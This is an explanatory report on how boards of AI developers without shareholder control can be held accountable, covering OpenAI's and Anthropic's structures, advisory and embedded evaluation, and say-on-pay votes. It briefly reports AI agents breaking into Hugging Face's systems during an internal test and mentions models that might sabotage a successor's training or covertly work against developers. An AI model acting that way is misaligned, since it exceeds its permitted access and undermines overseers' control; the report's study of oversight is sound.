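# Holding AI Developers' Boards Accountable for Safety Decisions Without Shareholders: Advisory Review and Legal Liability

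## What shareholders do, and which AI developers lack them

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and supervises the managers who run daily operations. Each director owes the corporation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally for the corporation and its purpose. In an ordinary company, the shareholders, who invest money in exchange for shares, watch over the directors and have legal powers to act when the directors fail.

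The boards of AI developers are responsible for safety decisions, meaning decisions to train, test, use internally, release, delay or withdraw an AI model in view of the harm it could do. Most of the people a bad safety decision would hurt own no shares, and the shareholders may well profit from it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have each built a structure that reduces investors' control over these decisions. This addresses the conflict of interest, but a board that need not answer to investors may end up answering to nobody. Two possible substitutes for shareholder accountability are legal liability and advisory review, in which people examine a board's decision but the board can reject their conclusion. Judging either substitute requires knowing what shareholders can do to a board.

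Boards rarely make safety decisions themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. So when a developer releases an unsafe model, the complaint against its directors will usually be that they chose the wrong chief executive, supervised badly or failed to step in. Anyone with power over the directors can influence the model only indirectly, through the directors and then management.

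### Four powers over a board

If a developer released a model that helped strangers break into hospital networks, and its directors had seen warnings, shareholders could respond in four ways.

Shareholders could vote the directors out. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. (If directors serve staggered terms of several years, shareholders normally need to show cause.) This is the strongest of the four powers, and much of its effect comes before a release, because directors who expect to lose their seats tend to listen to shareholders. It does less after the release. A new board can withdraw the model and dismiss the chief executive, but the hospitals have already suffered the break-ins. Using the power also requires a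 majority, which may not exist if the model is selling well.

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to a vote, asking it, say, to publish its test results or let outsiders examine a model before release. Delaware law leaves the management of the business to the directors, so most votes on policy are only requests, and a board may refuse one that a majority supports. Votes on mergers and changes to the company's charter are binding. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta pushed back for years against shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to US$18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. The activists had identified a real and expensive problem, but their proposals gave them no way to make Meta deal with it.

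Shareholders could sue, usually through a derivative suit, which one of them brings on the corporation's behalf against the directors who harmed it. Any money recovered goes to the corporation, so the hospitals in the example would get none of it. Derivative suits are attractive because a shareholder with a small holding can bring one without first persuading a majority. Shareholders can also demand to inspect some of the company's records, which is often how they find out whether the directors saw the warnings.

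Finally, shareholders could sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, new capital costs more, and managers paid in shares lose money. Shareholders can sell without calling a meeting or hiring a lawyer. But harm to third parties lowers the share price only to the extent that investors expect it to cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If nobody could make the developer compensate the hospitals, investors would have little financial reason to sell.

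People who want a return on their money hold all four powers, and can use them against a board that delays a safe and profitable model as readily as against one that releases a dangerous model. A developer without shareholder control therefore lacks a form of accountability that is only indirectly connected to safety. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on who, if anyone, takes the shareholders' place.

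### The legal forms

Shareholders in an ordinary business corporation formally have all four powers, but founders often keep most of the votes by issuing themselves a special class of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors do not seem to mind the arrangement much, which suggests that the threat of selling puts little pressure on founders to share control.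 The returns do not prove that weak shareholder votes are good for a company, since the founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on them.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders. Its directors must balance investors' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit written into its charter. PBC status does not by itself take away any shareholder's vote.

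A nonstock corporation issues no shares, and most US charities take this form. Some have members, people to whom the corporation's documents give votes or similar rights. A professional association whose members elect its board is a familiar example. Those members have something close to a shareholder's power to choose directors, though they have nothing to sell. Many charities have no members apart from the directors themselves, and there the board picks its own successors. Nobody outside the boardroom can elect or remove anyone. (The vocabulary sets a trap here. California calls many of its charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations", and these have no shareholders and are not PBCs in the Delaware sense.)

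A purpose trust is not a corporation and has no shareholders. Its trustees hold property to advance a stated purpose. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue them, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do so. A purpose trust can own shares in a company, and its trustees can then cast any votes those shares carry.

Developers combine these forms, and no leading AI developer is today wholly without shareholders. Google and Meta belong to listed groups. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, recently sold shares to the public. OpenAI builds its models in a PBC with outside investors, and Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. Only the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that sits above OpenAI's PBC, has no shareholders.

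### OpenAI: a charity above a company

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity that controls the business took the name OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker puts the Foundation's stake at 26% of the company. The holders of the other 74% do not choose the board. According to the legal scholars Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block the company's actions on safety and security.

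The Foundation itself has no shareholders to exercise any of the four powers. Its directors appoint one another. There is no shareholders' meeting at which to submit a proposal, there are no shares to sell, and there is no shareholder, the usual plaintiff, to bring a derivative suit.

OpenAI Group PBC does have shareholders, but most of them have almost no say in its safety decisions. Fried and Reiter read the company's rules as requiring its directors to ignore investors entirely on safety and security, and as allowing them to put the mission ahead of profit on everything else. Most of these shareholders cannot vote the directors out, whether they think a model was delayed for too long or released too soon. An investor who objects to a delay will also struggle to complain that the directors disregarded her financial interests, because the rules required them to. She can try to sell her shares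 if she finds a buyer and the terms of her investment allow it.

The Foundation is also a shareholder, and a well-motivated one, with the strongest of the four powers in full, but its directors and the company's are largely the same people. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who, Stokel-Walker reports, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. It helps to have a second person with some distance from the company. But if the Foundation's board reviewed whether the company's board had handled a release badly, most of the reviewers would still be judging their own conduct.

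The charity also has money at stake, since it owns about a quarter of the business it is supposed to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thought the 2025 settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. She also said that outsiders find it hard to tell how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little, a point that may matter more for accountability.

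### Anthropic: shareholders who do not choose most of the board

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stock anyone can buy, but its shareholders do not control the board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
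|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in all on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
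| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Class F share carries enough votes to decide nearly every question put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The seven founders hold it through a limited liability company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote and a majority normally decides. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). So public investors can decide a general vote only when the founders fail to agree. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

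Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each of Anthropic's founders at the end of September 2026, counting certain stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company. On those figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but cast more than half of the general votes. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the gifts will not weaken the Class F share.

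If fewer than three of the founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. The trust would still choose its own directors, and Class A holders would then elect the rest.

That trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is unusual. Many technology founders keep control through special stock, but very few give control of most board seats to outsiders with no money in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter to create the Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round, and gave all of it to the trust. There are meant to be five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and, like the board of a charity without members, elect their own successors.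 Lichtenberg counted four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trustees choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. They do not run the company or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either. They can only elect and remove the directors who could. If Anthropic were about to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could advise against it and replace directors who ignored the advice. But they could not halt the release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can with OpenAI's models. Replacing directors takes time, and there may be little time before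 a release.

The trustees can lose their board majority when one of their seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examined the company's charter shortly before the listing. One of the trustees' four seats had been vacant since a director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the trustees and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the board had split along those lines over a release, he would have decided the outcome, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, but they had not done so by early October.

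Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, describe a "kill switch" that lets a super-majority of shareholders terminate Anthropic's trust and remove the directors it appointed. They consider this the most important difference from OpenAI, whose charity investors cannot remove. loops looked for this power in Anthropic's charter as amended in September and did not find it. The charter did let the Class T share become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and a super-majority of several classes of shareholder. loops inferred that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After the prospectus came out, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety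 of parties.

These accounts are compatible. An override exists, it is hard to use, and with the listing, people who work at Anthropic seem to have gained much of the power to use it. If thezvi has this right, it weakens Fried and Reiter's case for the override. They expected it to keep trustees attentive to investors, who could dismiss them for sacrificing too much profit. An override that founders and employees can use keeps trustees attentive to management, whose safety decisions the directors they appoint are supposed to supervise. Public shareholders can only sell their shares or bring whatever suits the courts allow.

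### November 2023

Even without shareholders, a charity's directors cannot simply do as they like, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. The charity, then called OpenAI, Inc., controlled a for-profit subsidiary whose investors had no vote over the charity's board. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors were entitled to do this, and no shareholder could overrule them.

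The directors held out for four days. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered Altman a job. Investors also pressed the directors. If the staff had left, the board would have kept its full legal authority over a company with almost no employees. The board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

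Why the directors dismissed him remains in dispute. Fried and Reiter write that safety was apparently part of the reason. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The reason affects how one judges the directors, but it matters less for understanding why they lost. The employees and Microsoft had no votes, but they had labour and money that the company could not do without, and they could credibly threaten to take them elsewhere. A shareholder exercises much the same power by selling, except that the sale leaves the company's staff and computers in place.

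Fried and Reiter pair the episode with one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that a group of independent directors would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, divestment by several US states and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently, which they had tried to prevent. The usual worry is that such guardians will do too little, under pressure from founders, investors and employees paid in shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, damaging both the investors and the mission.

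The argument rests on only two cases, and the OpenAI part relies on a guess about how safe the company would have been if the board had never acted. It seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that a board without shareholders still depends on people who can leave, and that they can force it to reverse itself within days.

Employees can force an AI developer to act, but not necessarily in the interest of safety. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together in support of the chief executive, and won. Fried and Reiter also record that the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. They left a few at a time, and OpenAI continued to operate without them.

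## How non-binding review of a safety decision works

Advisory review gives people with safety objections, such as the safety researchers who left OpenAI, a way to put them to the board before it decides. The reviewers may be employees, a standing panel of outsiders or an organisation working under contract. The review's effectiveness depends heavily on when the reviewers hear about a model, what they can inspect, who picked them, what they can publish and whether anyone has to reply to them. A developer can weaken a review through any of these seemingly administrative arrangements without refusing to hold one.

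### Why reviewers seldom have the last word

Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a corporation's board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Directors may take advice, leave daily decisions to executives and sign contracts that limit what the company can do. But they may not use an ordinary contract or a board resolution to give up their judgement on the most important questions. If a developer's directors promised a panel of outside scientists that they would release no model without its consent, a court might well refuse to enforce the promise, because releasing a model is among the most important decisions an AI company makes.

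The law on how much authority a board can sign away is still unsettled. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's consent for a long list of decisions, though the judge thought many of the terms would have been lawful in the charter. Within months, the state legislature added section 122(18), which lets a corporation promise its shareholders that it will get the consent of a particular person or body before it acts. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued too late. Under section 122(18), a developer with shareholders can probably give outside scientists a veto through a contract with one of them, but the section does not cover a contract with the scientists alone.

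The charter is a safer place for such a veto. In a company with stock, the directors propose the change, the shareholders approve it, and the amended charter is public. But under section 141(a), anyone who receives the board's powers through the charter also takes on the matching duties, so a reviewer who could stop a release might have to defend that decision in court. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests a narrower device, a "golden share" that an outside organisation could use only to stop certain violations of the company's mission. Shareholders can usually vote as they please, so the organisation might avoid most of a director's duties.

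The charter of a nonstock corporation can also give powers to someone other than the board, or create a member whose only right is to consent to specified decisions. Unless the charter provides otherwise, however, the board of a Delaware nonstock corporation can amend the charter by its own vote. The directors of a charity without members could therefore give a panel a veto and later revoke it, so a lasting veto would need a charter provision that makes repeal depend on the panel's consent. California is stricter. The board of a charity incorporated there can delegate management to almost anyone, but must keep ultimate direction of the charity's affairs.

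A board can give many of its powers to a committee of its own directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one such committee, and it can order a halt, while outside reviewers could only recommend one.

A power to appoint directors, such as the one Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds, raises few legal problems, but it does not let its holders make the board's decisions. Directors must use their own judgement, whoever elected them, so the trustees cannot instruct even the directors they appointed to vote against a release. Choosing trustworthy directors also requires less expertise than deciding on a release, because the trustees do not need to know how to interpret a safety test.

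Meta's Oversight Board, which hears disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the closest example of an outside body that makes decisions for a company rather than only advising it. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Meta has promised to carry out their rulings on whether an individual post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. They can only make recommendations on Meta's general policies. This division is compatible with corporate law, because a company that restores one photograph on an outsider's orders is still running its own business. If Meta broke its promise, a court would normally award compensation instead of ordering it to comply.

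This arrangement does not transfer easily to AI safety. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and each may be worth billions of dollars. A ruling on one AI model would affect the business much more like a ruling on Meta's policies than a ruling on one post. Developers have little commercial reason to give up control of such decisions, even where the law would allow it.

### When the reviewers hear about it

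A review can start automatically or at management's request. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, the internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on every covered model before release. Management can overrule the group but cannot easily skip its review. Meta's Oversight Board also does not depend entirely on management for its cases, because users can appeal to it and a committee of its members selects which cases to hear.

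Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept the power to decide what its outside ethics board saw and when. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a Texas school, the company announced without first consulting the board that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid the criticism. The resignations seem to have had more effect than the board's vote, but the members who left could not use that form of pressure again.

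Outside reviewers of AI models are more often brought in too late than left out entirely. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received a model's final checkpoint, the last saved version, shortly before its public release. By then the company has usually settled on a launch date, and a bad finding is most disruptive. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, also points out that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. For instance, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. Other risks depend on whether the company's monitoring works, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

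Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking work as an evaluator inside AI companies when it made the argument. But the events of July 2026 support the argument. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review timed for the public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Few developers have committed to a firm trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A developer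 that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so better rules are evidently feasible. A company may behave better or worse than its written policy suggests, but a reviewer who complains that management should have consulted her needs a written rule to cite.

### What the reviewers can see

At a minimum, a developer can give its reviewers the finished product, which any customer can test. It can also provide unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, training records, logs of what models did inside the company, and conversations with the staff who built the models. Each addition lets reviewers check more of the developer's claims but exposes more of its trade secrets.

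METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had fairly deep access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its August 2026 report analysed the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and counted more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. That would be hard to do without OpenAI's own records. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so METR knew what to ask about. An evaluator that relies on a developer for information cannot ask about an incident the developer has not disclosed.

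Reviewers also learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's report. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which could be true even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is right.

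A month earlier, both leading developers had promised much more openness. On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei wanted these "embedded" evaluators to assess whether a company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during training.

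Anthropic began the arrangement in October with six METR employees. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

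OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length, and they are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with near-employee access; Anthropic cannot veto publication |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Narrow task; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
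| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
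| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Anthropic has given one evaluator most of what Amodei promised, but OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Its evaluators cannot read employees' Slack messages and can speak only to some of the staff. METR proposed studying internal incidents and surveying misbehaviour broadly, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. All four agreements cover model behaviour or the tests and monitoring around models. As thezvi observes, none covers the first of Amodei's tasks, checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it plans a longer assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

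In December, thezvi returned to the subject in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and judged that neither company had provided full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. That seems a little harsh on Anthropic, given the terms it has announced. But until METR publishes its assessments, outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of how the access works in practice.

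### Who picks and pays them

A badly chosen panel can collapse quickly, as Google's did in 2019. That March, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI ethics and chose every member itself. They included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Employees petitioned against James's appointment, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced that he would not serve. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

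A company is more likely to pick agreeable reviewers without anyone noticing than to appoint a panel that provokes a revolt. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who are employees. They know the systems far better than an outsider could, but the people whose plans they review also control their careers. Outside evaluators face less direct pressure, but those who want to be invited to examine the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one. Reuters reports concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

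Paying reviewers complicates advisory review. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. The total of about $15,000 is probably too little to corrupt a professor, but it is certainly not enough to pay for months of technical work. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Meta funded the trust behind the board several years in advance, so it cannot respond to a ruling it dislikes by stopping the next payment, although it does appoint the trustees.

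Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a demanding standard for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is less clear who else will pay them. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, while the developers they assess are among the richest companies in the world. Commercial evaluators may also be tempted by offers from those developers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, though few auditors of any kind receive such an offer from a client.

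One remedy is to have the reviewers report directly to the board instead of to the executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends this for internal auditors, employees who check whether a company's risk management works. He concedes that senior managers can still capture them. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for involving internal audit.

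A non-binding review by someone the board chooses works best when the directors want to know what management is doing. It is much less useful for judging the directors' own decisions, because they are choosing their own examiner. Listed companies often ask shareholders to ratify the choice of financial auditor, which gives people outside the board at least a small say, but a charity without members has no similar group to ask.

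### What they write and what the public sees

In a useful report, the reviewers tell the directors what they examined, what the developer withheld, what they concluded and how confident they are. Often they are not very confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that they are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A board that wants to release a model can treat this uncertainty as permission to do so.

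Reviewers can judge more reliably when they ask whether a company did what it said it would do. They can establish whether anybody ran the test that the company's policy required and whether a manager saw the result, even if they can't predict how a model will behave in a million conversations. This makes it more disappointing that OpenAI's first agreements omit the question of whether the company did what it said it would.

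Reviewers may also reach a clear conclusion but be unable to make it public. Developers already publish a great deal about their own models, but Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His answer to this was embedded evaluators. But Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

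Anthropic then conceded much of this to METR. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. OpenAI's terms with Apollo also rule out redactions made only to hide an unfavourable finding, but they bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her manager had dismissed a warning about a model, and no document recorded the conversation, OpenAI would decide whether the public heard about it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. All three dismissed researchers think OpenAI's arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. The terms give them a fair case,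 though they are in dispute with their former employer.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any limits on access. Prompt publication matters because a report that appears six months after a release is too late to help anyone stop the release, although it can still embarrass the directors.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change, so they can keep their findings confidential. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so if it also had to keep its findings confidential, it would have to rely on persuading the people it was criticising.

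### Whether anyone has to answer

A board can ignore even a clear and timely report. Meta has made this slightly harder for itself by committing to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's policy recommendations within 60 days and explain what it will do about each. It can refuse a recommendation, but it has to say so, and others can then judge its reasons. Members of Axon's ethics board had little recourse except to resign. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendations to management, so the chief executive could overrule the group without most of the directors knowing.

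The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, partly addresses this problem. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and then an independent auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to designate an independent board committee, which receives reports from the internal teams and outside evaluators and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

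That gives a critical report a definite recipient, which most ethics boards' reports lacked. If a committee takes its task seriously, its members will find it awkward to claim later that nobody told them. But the four commitments do not require the committee to answer the evaluators in writing or to publish anything. They also let the company decide what counts as an issue and when it is fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method; the companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

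The accord specifies neither a level of access nor a deadline, so a signatory could keep it by doing very little. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord, and thezvi accepts that this is plausible. OpenAI could keep the accord and still break Altman's promise of employee-level access.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legally requiring embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a developer from dismissing its evaluators after an unwelcome report. At present, that protection seems to depend largely on contracts and the developer's concern for its reputation. To keep a board from ignoring the evaluators, the law would also need to require directors to reply, ideally with reasons and before the release.

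Even when a board publicly refuses to follow a reviewer's advice, it faces pressure only if someone who can act on the refusal objects to it. No outsider has a vote at the OpenAI Foundation, so the pressure would have to come from its employees, its regulators or the directors' own consciences.

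## Evidence from shareholders' advisory votes

Shareholders of listed companies regularly vote on executives' pay. Most of these "say on pay" votes do not bind the board, so economists have had more than twenty years to study how boards respond to advice they are free to ignore. Executive pay differs greatly from AI safety, but researchers have measured no other non-binding check on boards as thoroughly. Their studies also offer evidence on whether directors respond to the advice itself or to what shareholders could do next, which matters a great deal for a board without shareholders.

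### How the votes work

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the votes compulsory for most listed companies. They must hold one at least every three years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Shareholder Influence on Executive Compensation* (2025), and most do so every year. Shareholders vote on pay that the company has already awarded. Under the statute, the result does not bind the company, overrule any board decision, or change or add to the directors' fiduciary duties.

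Boards rarely lose shareholders' advisory votes. The Regulatory Review reports that the failure rate fell from 5% in 2022 to 1% in 2025, the lowest on record. Those figures seem to count only votes that boards lost outright. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, expects a board to respond once opposition passes 30%. By that stricter measure, about 7% of votes failed in the 2010s.

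Britain was the first country to require an advisory shareholder vote on directors' pay, starting with financial years that ended in December 2002. Since 2013, shareholders in its listed companies have cast a binding vote at least every three years on the policy for directors' future pay, and an advisory vote every year on what directors actually received. *Wednesday 20th June 2012* (Parallel Parliament, 2012) records ministers' explanation to Parliament that a company that loses the advisory vote must hold a binding vote on its policy the following year. Losing an advisory vote has no such automatic consequence for an American board.

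The British government now wants to end the annual vote but keep the binding one. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation paper of 7 September, argues that shareholders have already approved the policy and that companies could make better use of the time at their annual meetings. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that Railpen, the rail workers' pension fund, was "disappointed" by the proposal. The consultation closed on 30 November, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months.

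In its argument, the government overlooks the difference between approving a policy and judging how directors have applied it. In the first five months of 2026, according to FTI Consulting, 5.4% of the British companies it tracked faced significant opposition in the advisory vote on their pay reports. Similarly, outsiders might approve of an AI developer's entire safety policy and still object to how the directors applied it to a particular release.

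### Why most shareholder proposals are only requests

Shareholders' proposals on other subjects are usually advisory too, because Delaware law leaves management to the board and lets shareholders bind it only in a few areas, such as amending the bylaws. *Stockholder Proposals* (Fisch, Haan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of wording proposals as recommendations to guidance issued in 1976 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Under that guidance, a proposal that dictates to the board may be unlawful, but one that recommends something is acceptable. Goldberg and Mencher, in *The Corporate Governance Advisor*, count nearly 3,000 proposals to large and mid-sized American companies over three years, of which fewer than 20 were binding.

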